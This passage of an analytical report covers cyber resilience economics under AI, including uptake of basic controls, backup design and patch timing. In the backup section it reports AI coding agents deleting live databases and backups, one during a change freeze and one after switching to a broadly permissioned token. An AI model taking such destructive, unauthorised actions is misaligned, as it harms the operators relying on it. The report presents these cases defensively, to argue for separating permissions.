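*Trickle-down cyber economics*, an article in the cybersecurity news outlet The Record, reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations held a certificate in February 2024. The UK government issued 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025, still under 1 percent of those eligible. Some organisations will have similar controls without a certificate, but 72 percent of the uncertified organisations in DSIT's survey used no other security scheme or standard. If the controls are such a good deal, this low uptake needs an explanation.

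One reason is the security externality, the part of the loss that falls on others, such as patients who suffer fraud after criminals steal a hospital's records. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later extended their model to include these losses. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that their extension raises the best level of spending for society by at most 37 percent of the expected loss to others. If the hospital's own expected loss is $200,000 and other people's is $300,000, the ceiling on spending rises from about $74,000 to $184,000. A hospital that counts only its own losses has no financial reason to spend more than the lower figure.

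The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about resilience in general, whose benefits are spread so widely that each organisation has reason to invest too little. Governments can respond with tax credits, purchasing rules or legal liability. The contracts that pushed organisations into Cyber Essentials are one example of a purchasing rule that worked.

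Short planning horizons, one of the obstacles that UKCIP listed, are another reason. Suppose a hospital could pay $200,000 for a system that would save $40,000 a year for ten years. Preston, Dow and Berkhout (2013), in *The Climate Adaptation Frontier*, report that the US government discounted future costs and benefits at 7 percent a year when assessing its policies and investments. At that rate, the savings are worth about $281,000 today, so the system is a good purchase. But a manager who must recover the money within three years counts only $120,000 in savings and turns the system down.

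Organisations may also misjudge their own security. In DSIT's surveys, organisations without certificates were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as certified ones. Yet some certified organisations told interviewers that they had found gaps in their defences only by going through certification.

Finally, people may refuse a measure because it costs more or achieves less than its advocates believe. For years, for example, engineers' calculations suggested that insulating homes would pay for itself through lower heating bills, which made it look like a no-regret way to cut emissions. The economists Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested this in Michigan, in a randomised trial of a federal programme that insulates low-income families' homes for free. The energy savings fell far short of the engineers' projections and did not cover the cost of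 the work. Few families signed up, even after a lot of encouragement from the researchers, which suggests that the paperwork and disruption deterred them.

The same could happen with security, because a supplier's estimate of how many attacks its product stops is a projection, like the engineers' estimate of heating savings. When a measure looks profitable but few people adopt it, an assessor should look for hidden costs and measured results before blaming short-sightedness.

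### Why governments underinvest

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined why governments neglect resilience. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. They expect restrictions on AI models to gain a few months at most, and would rather strengthen defenses where harm occurs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, helps whether or not a would-be attacker has used AI.

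Their explanation is mostly about political capacity. To build resilience, a government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies, set up early warning systems and help thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses. They argue that the US federal government is bad at this because decades of added procedures and veto points have slowed it. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can often act alone. It is also more morally satisfying, since the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

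This explains why the United States might neglect measures that are worth their cost, but it cannot be the only reason such measures are neglected. The British government set up a scheme, at what DSIT calls minimal cost to itself, but few organisations joined. Resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, but someone still has to pay for it. Being told to harden its systems without extra funding may burden a small hospital more than a licensing rule would burden a large AI company.

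### When preparing for today's threats is not enough

Climate researchers have criticised the idea of starting with present dangers. *The dynamics of vulnerability* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2015) argued that adapting to today's variable weather may not prepare people for climate change and can sometimes leave them more vulnerable. The review covered more than 150 publications, according to *Adaptation Policy* (2015), a short summary in Nature Climate Change. In one case, people in Ghana whose farming and fishing were at risk began making charcoal for extra income. This helped them in the short term but degraded the forest and exposed their communities to greater danger later.

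Preston and colleagues objected that no-regret and win-win measures were "politically expedient" because they avoid trade-offs that might otherwise block action. They thought planners had focused so much on which measures they could justify that they neglected what people would eventually need. Measures for present conditions and modest change were unlikely to be enough if climate change continued unabated.

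Both criticisms apply to AI, since a defence that stops a slow-moving gang may miss AI agents that finish an attack overnight. If AI doubles the rate of attacks in the earlier example of a $60,000 measure and a potential loss of $4 million, the result depends on how well the measure works against the new attackers.

| Situation | Yearly attack rate | Share of loss prevented | Net benefit a year | Expected loss that remains |
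|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5% | 50% | +$40,000 | $100,000 |
| More attacks of the same kind | 10% | 50% | +$140,000 | $200,000 |
| More attacks, and faster | 10% | 20% | +$20,000 | $320,000 |
| More attacks, and much faster | 10% | 10% | −$20,000 | $360,000 |

In the last row, a measure that is worth its cost today has become a waste of money, so an assessor who looked only at present crime would have wrongly called it no-regret.

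The third row illustrates Preston and colleagues' objection. The measure still pays for itself, so the hospital has no reason to regret it. But the remaining expected loss is more than three times what it was, and the hospital may have postponed harder decisions because it felt protected. A government could likewise pay for basic security everywhere and use that as a reason not to decide whether to restrict the most dangerous AI models.

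One reply is that a measure can be insufficient without being a mistake. A hospital that cannot withstand today's criminals is unlikely to withstand more capable ones. Preston and colleagues themselves describe an "adaptation deficit", meaning a system is poorly adapted even to present conditions, and argue that such deficits bring it closer to the limit of what it can cope with. In 2013 they put the cost of overdue repairs to American infrastructure at $2 trillion, and noted that these repairs would compete for money with preparations for future change.

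Preparing for the larger change has its own risks. Preston and colleagues mention a desalination plant built to secure Melbourne's water supply, which critics called maladaptive because they doubted the city needed it or that it was worth its cost in the long run. Skipping basic controls to prepare for an extreme AI attack could be a similar mistake.

The reply is a good defense of measures that close existing gaps, but it does not justify stopping there. A sensible buyer would prefer measures that work however an attacker operates, such as an offline copy of records, and would avoid long contracts for the rest. The decisions that Preston and colleagues worry about, such as who pays for protection and whether to restrict certain technologies, need their own deadlines so that the easy measures do not displace them.

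### Little evidence for the AI columns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work in an AI context. It describes procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature and software for detecting AI-generated content as at an early stage. Its examples, such as offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, draw on experience with threats that did not involve AI. Results may differ between countries and communities.

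Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*) had a related problem when assessing Australia's resilience to AI-enabled cyber, chemical and biological attacks. They found indicators, such as international rankings of health preparedness, but no agreed baseline for adequate preparedness. A country may rank above its neighbours while all of them are badly prepared.

Funding for such research is still small. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for projects on protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that recent AI incidents have improved understanding of how to respond and recover, but that gaps remain in applying it.

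The lack of evidence is less of a problem for measures that are worthwhile against existing threats, because records of past crimes, fires and outbreaks can support them. For futures with more capable attackers, assessors need to know how much of a measure's protection would remain. Organisations could start finding out by hiring testers to attack their systems with AI tools. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend extending such tests to schools, hospitals and power grids. If a hospital learned that its measure stopped half of the simulated attacks by people but only a tenth of those by AI agents, it would know which row of the table to plan for.

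## Backups that survive a destructive attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A wiper is malicious software that destroys data to cause damage, and there is no key to recover it. An organisation with an intact copy of its data can restore its files after either kind of attack without the attacker's help.

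Attackers target backups to stop victims from recovering. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes a shift among ransomware gangs towards "recovery denial". In 2025 they systematically attacked backup servers, the identity services that decide who may sign in, and the consoles that control an organisation's virtual machines. A nightly copy to a second server on the same network is therefore an early target for a competent gang.

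Many victims still recover their data from backups. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security vendor's survey of 2,158 managers and executives in 17 countries, found that 56 percent of attacks encrypted data and that recovery cost $1.7 million on average. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* reports from the same survey that 66 percent of victims restored data from backups, up from 54 percent a year earlier, and that 48 percent paid the ransom, so some must have done both.

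### What AI changes

AI could make these attacks faster, let one gang hit more victims at once, and let less skilled people take part, but the evidence for each is uneven. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports how quickly intruders now pass access to their partners, but ordinary scripts could explain that speed. The security vendor Elastio (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, showing that the attacks gangs claimed rose by about 50 percent in 2025 while ransom payments fell by about 8 percent. Gangs may exaggerate, and the figures do not show how much of the rise is due to AI.

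In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. This is the clearest case of one person doing a team's work. The criminal did not encrypt the data but threatened to publish it, so backups would not have helped.

Google Cloud (2026) reported that attackers in the 2025 investigations were building AI into their operations but still relied on basic security gaps. For now, then, the same backups work against attacks with and without AI. But a faster attack leaves less time to notice an intruder and unplug the backup server, so the backups have to be protected beforehand.

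AI can also destroy data with no attacker involved. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent evidently still had permission to delete data during the freeze.

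In two cases in 2026, the deletion also reached the backups. In one, Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of data and the backups while Alexey Grigorev, founder of the website DataTalks.Club, was using it to move to a new server, as OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records. Amazon, his cloud provider, recovered the data within 24 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that he then made more backups in more places, tested restoring them daily and added protection against deletion, and that none of these changes involved the agent.

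On 24 April 2026 another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent also deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had run into a problem with its credentials and used a different access token. PocketOS intended that token for a limited function, but it carried broad permissions, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost for good. The OECD entry describes significant loss, while PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports a happy ending thanks to the cloud provider.

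One set of permissions covered the data and its backups, so anyone who stole the token could also have destroyed both on purpose. Separating those permissions protects against accidents and attacks.

### Three cases

On 27 June 2017, a wiper called NotPetya hit the Danish shipping company Maersk. It looked like ransomware and arrived in an update to tax software that firms doing business in Ukraine had to use. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, says NotPetya stole an administrator's credentials and infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 servers and about 1,000 of Maersk's 1,200 applications.

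NotPetya did not infect the storage network, so Maersk could still recover data from backups. But the index of those backups was on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The malware had also ruined every connected copy of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that checks who users are and what they may do. Without it, Maersk could not get its rebuilt network working.

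One copy of Maersk's Active Directory survived because a power cut in Lagos had taken the local server offline. Maersk flew the drive to Copenhagen and rebuilt from it, which Banks thinks saved up to four weeks. Recovering Active Directory still took nine days. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that companies should aim for 24 hours.

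Estimates of Maersk's recovery time depend on what people count. Its chief executive said business was back to normal after two weeks. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says rebuilding the core systems took five weeks, and Banks says the company was not fully back online for three months. *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) gives Maersk's own cost estimate of $250 million to $300 million, while Banks said in 2025 that the attack and recovery had cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The first figure is safer to use because Maersk gave it to investors at the time.

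GitLab, a website where programmers store and share code, needed no attacker. On 31 January 2017 an engineer trying to repair a standby database deleted about 300 GB from the main one by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) goes through the copies that should have helped:

- The standby was empty, because engineers had just wiped it to repair it.
- The daily backup had been failing silently. The backup program was an older version than the database, and the mail system rejected the e-mails that should have warned staff.
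- GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough.
- A snapshot for the test system did exist. An engineer had happened to take it by hand about six hours earlier, for unrelated work.

GitLab recovered from the snapshot, which, like the copy Maersk used, existed by luck. Copying it back from slow disks took about 18 hours. The company lost roughly six hours of changes, affecting some 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them.

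On 26 September 2025, a battery fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while contractors were moving batteries, and 709 government systems went down. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), full recovery took 95 days. State auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $261 million), including social costs, while the centre's own estimate was 59.7 billion won.

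The journalist 김 reports the auditors' findings on recovery after the fire in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and the centre used seven of those recovery systems. Of 690 backup units, 237 were in the same room as the originals, and in some cases both burned. Twelve of the 58 top-priority systems took at least three weeks to restore.

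The largest known loss was G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files. It held 858 TB and had no backup, allegedly because it was too large, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*.

### The procedure, in order

1. Decide what must come back first. A hospital might choose sign-in, then patient records, then the pharmacy, and leave the staff newsletter until last. The list should follow dependencies, since a records system is useless if nobody can sign in to it.
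2. Keep several copies, with at least one offline or immutable and at least one in another building. The Daejeon backups show why a separate machine in the same room is not enough.
3. Separate the credentials that can delete copies from those that run the live systems. No AI agent and no everyday administrator account should hold both.
4. Back up the identity system, and store with it whatever a restore needs: the index of the backups, the encryption keys, the instructions and a list of phone numbers. The Daejeon centre had written a manual for battery fires but kept it only on one official's PC.
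5. Keep some copies for longer than an intruder may go unnoticed. An intruder's hidden tools will be in any copy made after the break-in. Mandiant found a median of 14 days before discovery, and Help Net Security gives 25 days for victims who learned of the intrusion from outsiders. The Mandiant figure includes spies, who try to stay hidden, so ransom gangs may well strike sooner, but *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* warns that some attackers may stay for over a year.
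6. Rehearse a full restore onto clean machines, time it, and make one named person responsible. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* cites a 2026 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software: nine in ten security leaders believed they could recover quickly, but only 28 percent fully restored their data.

Restoring a clean old copy loses all the work done since. Rebuilding the software from trusted sources, then checking and restoring the most recent data, is often better. Maersk rebuilt its Windows systems from a fresh design, which Banks estimates was eight to ten days faster than trying to clean the infected ones.

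### Offline or immutable

An offline backup, such as a tape in a safe, has no network connection to the systems it protects. An immutable backup stays connected, but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it until a set date.

| | Offline copy | Immutable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Any remote attack, including one with stolen administrator credentials | Deletion or encryption by anyone who uses the storage system's normal controls |
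| Fails if | Staff leave it connected, stop making it, or connect it while an intruder is active | The storage software has a flaw, the lock has an override, or the date passes |
| Data at risk | Everything since the last copy, perhaps a week | Usually hours or less |
| Main burden | Staff time, slower retrieval | Storage that nobody can free up early |

Powell told Dark Reading that NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy online backups, and he called offline backups the best thing to invest in. Banks recommended disconnecting backups in weekly rotation. Both were speaking in 2019, drawing on their experience of an attack that wrecked nearly everything connected. An immutable copy is more convenient and more recent than an offline one, but its protection depends on software working as promised. If AI makes software flaws much easier to find, that protection becomes less reliable, while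 an unplugged tape remains just as hard to reach. A hospital that can afford both should use the immutable copy for everyday recovery and the offline one as a last resort.

### How long a restore takes

The minimum time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the link:

*time = data in bits ÷ bits per second*

A hospital that had to copy 200 terabytes back from backup over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would need about 44 hours at full speed, or 89 hours at half speed, which is more realistic. It would then still have to check the data for hidden malware and rebuild the servers that use it.

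The slowest component limits how fast data can be restored. GitLab's disks delivered only about 60 megabits a second, and at that rate the hospital's 200 TB would take about ten months. A rehearsal would reveal such a bottleneck before a real recovery. Restoring the most urgent systems first also helps. If they need only 10 TB, the hospital could have that data back in a little over two hours at full speed, while staff work on paper.

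Copying 200 TB in an hour would take a link of about 444 gigabits a second, so very fast recovery needs a second system that is already running. South Korea has chosen this approach for its 76 most important systems and promises to restore them within an hour from separate data centres, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. The plan suits recovery from fires, but a live duplicate also repeats a malicious deletion almost immediately, so these systems still need offline or immutable copies.

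### Limits and costs

Backups do not protect against data theft. Coveware, a firm that handles ransom cases, reports in *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) that the average ransom payment rose 15 percent to $680,081 in the first quarter of 2026. It links the rise to data-theft-only attacks on large companies. The median payment fell 7 percent to $300,750, probably because smaller victims had better backups and refused to pay over theft alone.

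Secret corruption of records is harder to deal with than destruction, and false entries saved in an immutable copy can't be corrected there. Old copies help only if someone notices the changes, for instance by regularly comparing a sample of records with older versions and asking clinicians about unexplained differences.

Keeping old copies takes space. If 1 percent of the hospital's 200 TB changes each day, two weeks of changes add 28 TB, but a year adds 730 TB. Keeping only monthly versions after the first few weeks takes less space if the same files change repeatedly. Drills also take staff away from other work. Two drills a year, each taking twenty staff two days, use 80 working days.

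Retained copies can also conflict with duties to delete data. European data protection law lets people have their data erased in many circumstances, but an organisation cannot delete anything from an immutable copy until its lock expires. The organisation can keep a list of erasures and repeat them after any restore. It can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request, though it must then protect the keys as carefully as the data. A shorter lock is simpler but gives less protection against intruders who wait a long time before attacking.

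### Does it qualify?

A first isolated, tested copy of essential systems is no-regret under the climate test for most organisations that would suffer badly without their data, because fires, mistakes and existing criminal gangs already cause large losses. It fails the test for organisations that already have such a copy or could cheaply recreate their data.

Even a small loss per user can justify a backup, as G-Drive illustrates. Copying its 858 TB over a 10-gigabit link takes about eight days, and later backups need to copy only the changes. Suppose storage and upkeep cost $300 per terabyte a year, or about $257,000, and the data centre has a 1 percent chance of being lost each year. The backup would be worth its cost if losing the files cost more than $25.7 million. That is about $206 for each of the drive's 125,000 users, perhaps the value of one day's work for an official who has lost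 years of files.

Further protection needs its own justification, and some additions are low-regret at best. Keeping a year of daily copies, or a duplicate system that can take over within an hour, may be worthwhile for a national identity register but a waste of money for a small clinic.

In the earlier hospital example, backups ranked below the detection tool under minimax regret once the list of futures included secret corruption of records. Suppose the hospital adds older copies and regular checks of the records, which raise the score under secret corruption from 2 to 15 but lower it by one unit in every other future. The backups' largest regret falls from 38 to 25, and they now rank above the tool. They still pass the climate test, though with a net benefit of only 1 in the future where AI changes little. If the checks lowered the score by two more units, the improved backups would be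 low-regret at best.

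## Patching software quickly without breaking it

A patch is a change to a program that corrects a fault. Many patches close a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's makers never intended, such as reading other people's files. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of one. Unlike backups, which help an organisation recover after a break-in, patches remove some of the ways in. According to Mandiant, exploits were the most common way in during 2025, for the sixth year running, and accounted for 32 percent of the intrusions it investigated.

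Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the code that changed and work out what was wrong with it. Customers therefore need to install each patch before criminals write an exploit for the flaw. AI can speed up both installing patches and writing exploits, but a hospital still has to find an hour when its ward computers can restart.

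### How fast each side moves

Most publicly known software flaws are listed in an international catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23 percent of them on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. The median time from entry to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

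Other measures give much shorter times. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that Rapid7, another security company, found a median of five days in 2025, down from 8.5. Rapid7 counted the days until CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw to its list of exploited flaws. That list is shorter than VulnCheck's and probably favours flaws that attackers exploited quickly.

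Mandiant estimates that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before the patch exists. However, a few very early attacks can lower this average a lot. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 10 days after and a third 29 days after, the average is also seven days before the patch, yet a customer who patched quickly would have fixed two of the three flaws before attackers exploited them.

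Customers are taking longer to patch. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which studied more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, putting exploited flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. These data predate the AI models that caused alarm in 2026, so slow patching was already causing harm without them.

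### Flaws that AI finds

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so they could fix their software before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

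Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairing the flaws went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that some patches come out without an announcement, but it acknowledged that it was adding to an already overloaded system. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims.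 Anthropic says it withholds them because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

Later data resolve some of these doubts and support others. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that only about a tenth of 26,153 findings had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is under 2 percent of the total. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number of flaws fell from the five reported to one.

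So far, AI-assisted discovery of software flaws has not led to a matching rise in attacks. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. That is close to the general ratio of 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly catalogued ones. Many of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, and exploitation often comes to light months later, so the share may rise.

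The unpatched findings are a risk even if Anthropic keeps them secret, because others can find the same flaws. Garrity noticed that in 18 cases in the ledger, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. A criminal with a good model could find flaws just as quickly. A programme that pays for finding flaws but not for fixing them may therefore do little good, and it can overwhelm maintainers with reports. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, for example, a backlog forced curl to close its bug-reporting programme.

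### Official advice after Mythos

In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports. He expected AI to uncover many old flaws in quick succession. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the recommended order is to start with equipment that faces the internet, then work inwards. This makes sense because anyone in the world can try to attack such equipment, and according to Mandiant it typically lacks the detection software that would reveal an intruder.

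The UK's NCSC favours updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, but says patching alone will not be enough, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) similarly calls effective security controls the best defence as AI uncovers more flaws.

The United States turned its advice into a rule in June, when CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer action on lower-risk ones. The worst flaws have a three-day deadline, according to the security company Tenable (2026). Agencies must also look for signs that an intruder has already used these flaws, because a patch does not remove someone who got in before it was installed.

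Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them, and urged other organisations to follow it too. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

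### Waiting, rushing and poisoned updates

Delaying a patch leaves open a hole that attackers now know about, but installing it immediately may break the system, as CrowdStrike's customers learned in July 2024. The update may also carry malicious code, because an attacker who breaks into a software maker's systems can reach its customers through the update channel they trust.

In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden a backdoor (a secret way in) in updates from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates. In another case, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for about two years on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then added a backdoor to a version released in February 2024. Andres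 Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

Such an attack can also spread by itself. In September 2025, a worm stole login tokens from developers who use npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish infected versions of hundreds of those developers' packages.

Some developers now wait several days before taking a new package version. In September 2025, the makers of pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, added a setting that ignores any version until it has been public for a chosen time. Waiting works well against infections like the npm worm, because security companies scan new packages and usually catch bad ones within days. A delay of a few days would not have stopped the other two attacks, because the XZ Utils version was public for about five weeks before Freund's discovery and the SolarWinds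 updates circulated for about nine months.

Developers lose almost nothing by waiting a week to install new features, but an update that fixes a flaw under attack should be exempt from the wait. The exemption should depend on an independent notice about the flaw, since an attacker can describe any update as an urgent fix. Digital signatures are necessary, but they prove only who issued an update, not that it is safe. The malicious SolarWinds updates carried the company's genuine signature.

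### The best time to install a patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned the choice between waiting and rushing into a formula. An administrator should install a patch at the earliest time *t* when:

*p_fail(t) × cost of a failed patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a breach*

Here *p_fail(t)* is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet. It falls over time as other customers install the patch and report problems. The chance of a breach without the patch, *p_breach(t)*, rises as attackers share their tools.

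To estimate the chance that a patch is faulty, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, and three of the replacements were faulty too. Half of the 20 problems were found within about 17 days, but one took 500. Discoveries of new faults levelled off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers recommended installing patches at one of those two points. Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, later wrote in a mailing-list post that about one patch in six gets replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

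The recommendation to wait is a poor guide today. It rests on 20 faulty patches from a quarter of a century ago. Beattie and colleagues could not measure the chance of a breach and told administrators to estimate it locally. If attackers need only five days to exploit the worst flaws, waiting 10 days is too long. Waiting also relies on other people installing the patch first, and the researchers joked in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it.

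The formula can also give the wrong day. It gives the day when the two risks are equal, but the total risk is lowest when waiting another day would add as much risk of a breach as it removes risk of breakage.

Suppose waiting seven days cuts the chance that a patch breaks a server from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and that an outage would cost $100,000. Waiting then saves an expected $1,500 (1.5 percent of $100,000). Suppose also that a successful attack would cost $5 million. If the server faces the internet and has a 0.01 percent chance of being exploited each day, waiting a week adds an expected loss of $3,500 (7 × 0.01 percent × $5 million), so the administrator should install the patch immediately. If the server sits behind other defences and the daily chance is 0.001 percent, the expected loss from waiting is $350, so the administrator should wait.

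The table adds a row for the 43 days that organisations in Verizon's study typically took to patch. It assumes that the risk of breakage stays at 0.5 percent after the first week and that the daily chance of an attack does not change.

| Day of installation | Expected cost of breakage | Total with attack risk, exposed server | Total with attack risk, sheltered server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
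| 7 | $500 | $4,000 | $850 |
| 43 | $500 | $22,000 | $2,650 |

If the risk of breakage falls steadily during the first week, the two risks on the exposed server are equal after 2.8 days, at about $1,400 each. Leaving out the cost of installing, the formula would therefore give a wait of almost three days, at a total cost of $2,800, whereas installing at once costs $2,000.

A seven-day wait breaks even when the daily chance of compromise is about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,000. Nobody can estimate a chance that small with confidence, but an administrator often needs to know only whether a server's risk is above or below that threshold. The possibility of poisoned updates raises the threshold a little. If one update in 10,000 contained malicious code that would cost $5 million, and a week's wait would reveal it, waiting would be worth another $500. The total gain from waiting would then be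 $2,000, still less than the $3,500 risk on the exposed server.

Testing a patch on a copy of the server can replace most of the wait. If one day of testing cuts the risk of breakage as much as a week of waiting, the exposed server's expected cost is $500 for breakage and $500 for one day's exposure. That is $1,000 less than installing the patch untested, so the test is worth doing if it costs less than $1,000. If attackers became ten times as likely to strike, the day's exposure would cost $5,000, and testing first would cost more than skipping the test.

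### Deciding which flaws come first

Most organisations have far more unpatched flaws than they can fix in a week. The usual severity score, CVSS, rates how technically serious a flaw is, which is a poor guide to whether attackers will use it. If a hospital has 1,000 unpatched flaws and fixes 50 a week, it needs 20 weeks to fix them all. If attackers use 1.4 percent of flaws, they would use about 14 of those 1,000. A good ranking by likelihood of use could put those 14 in the first week's work.

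CISA's list of exploited flaws, which it started in 2021, is the simplest ranking. It includes only flaws that attackers have already used, so it comes too late for the first victims, and it is far from complete. Garrity reports that computers VulnCheck deliberately left vulnerable to attract attackers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck sells a rival list, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but CISA's free public list is still best treated as a minimum.

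The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead gives a free daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. The score does not estimate the chance of an attack on a particular hospital's server, so an administrator cannot use it directly in the calculation above. It is useful for deciding which of two similar flaws to fix first.

CISA's June order uses four criteria: whether the equipment is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can fully automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The first three help estimate the daily chance of an attack and the fourth helps estimate the loss, so the order is a rough version of the same calculation for people who don't have time to do it.

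Rankings of software flaws based on past attacks may become less reliable if AI makes exploits easy to write. Attackers could then use flaws they previously ignored, including minor ones that they combine. Organisations should still fix low-ranked flaws on a regular schedule, perhaps with the monthly updates.

### Equipment without a patch

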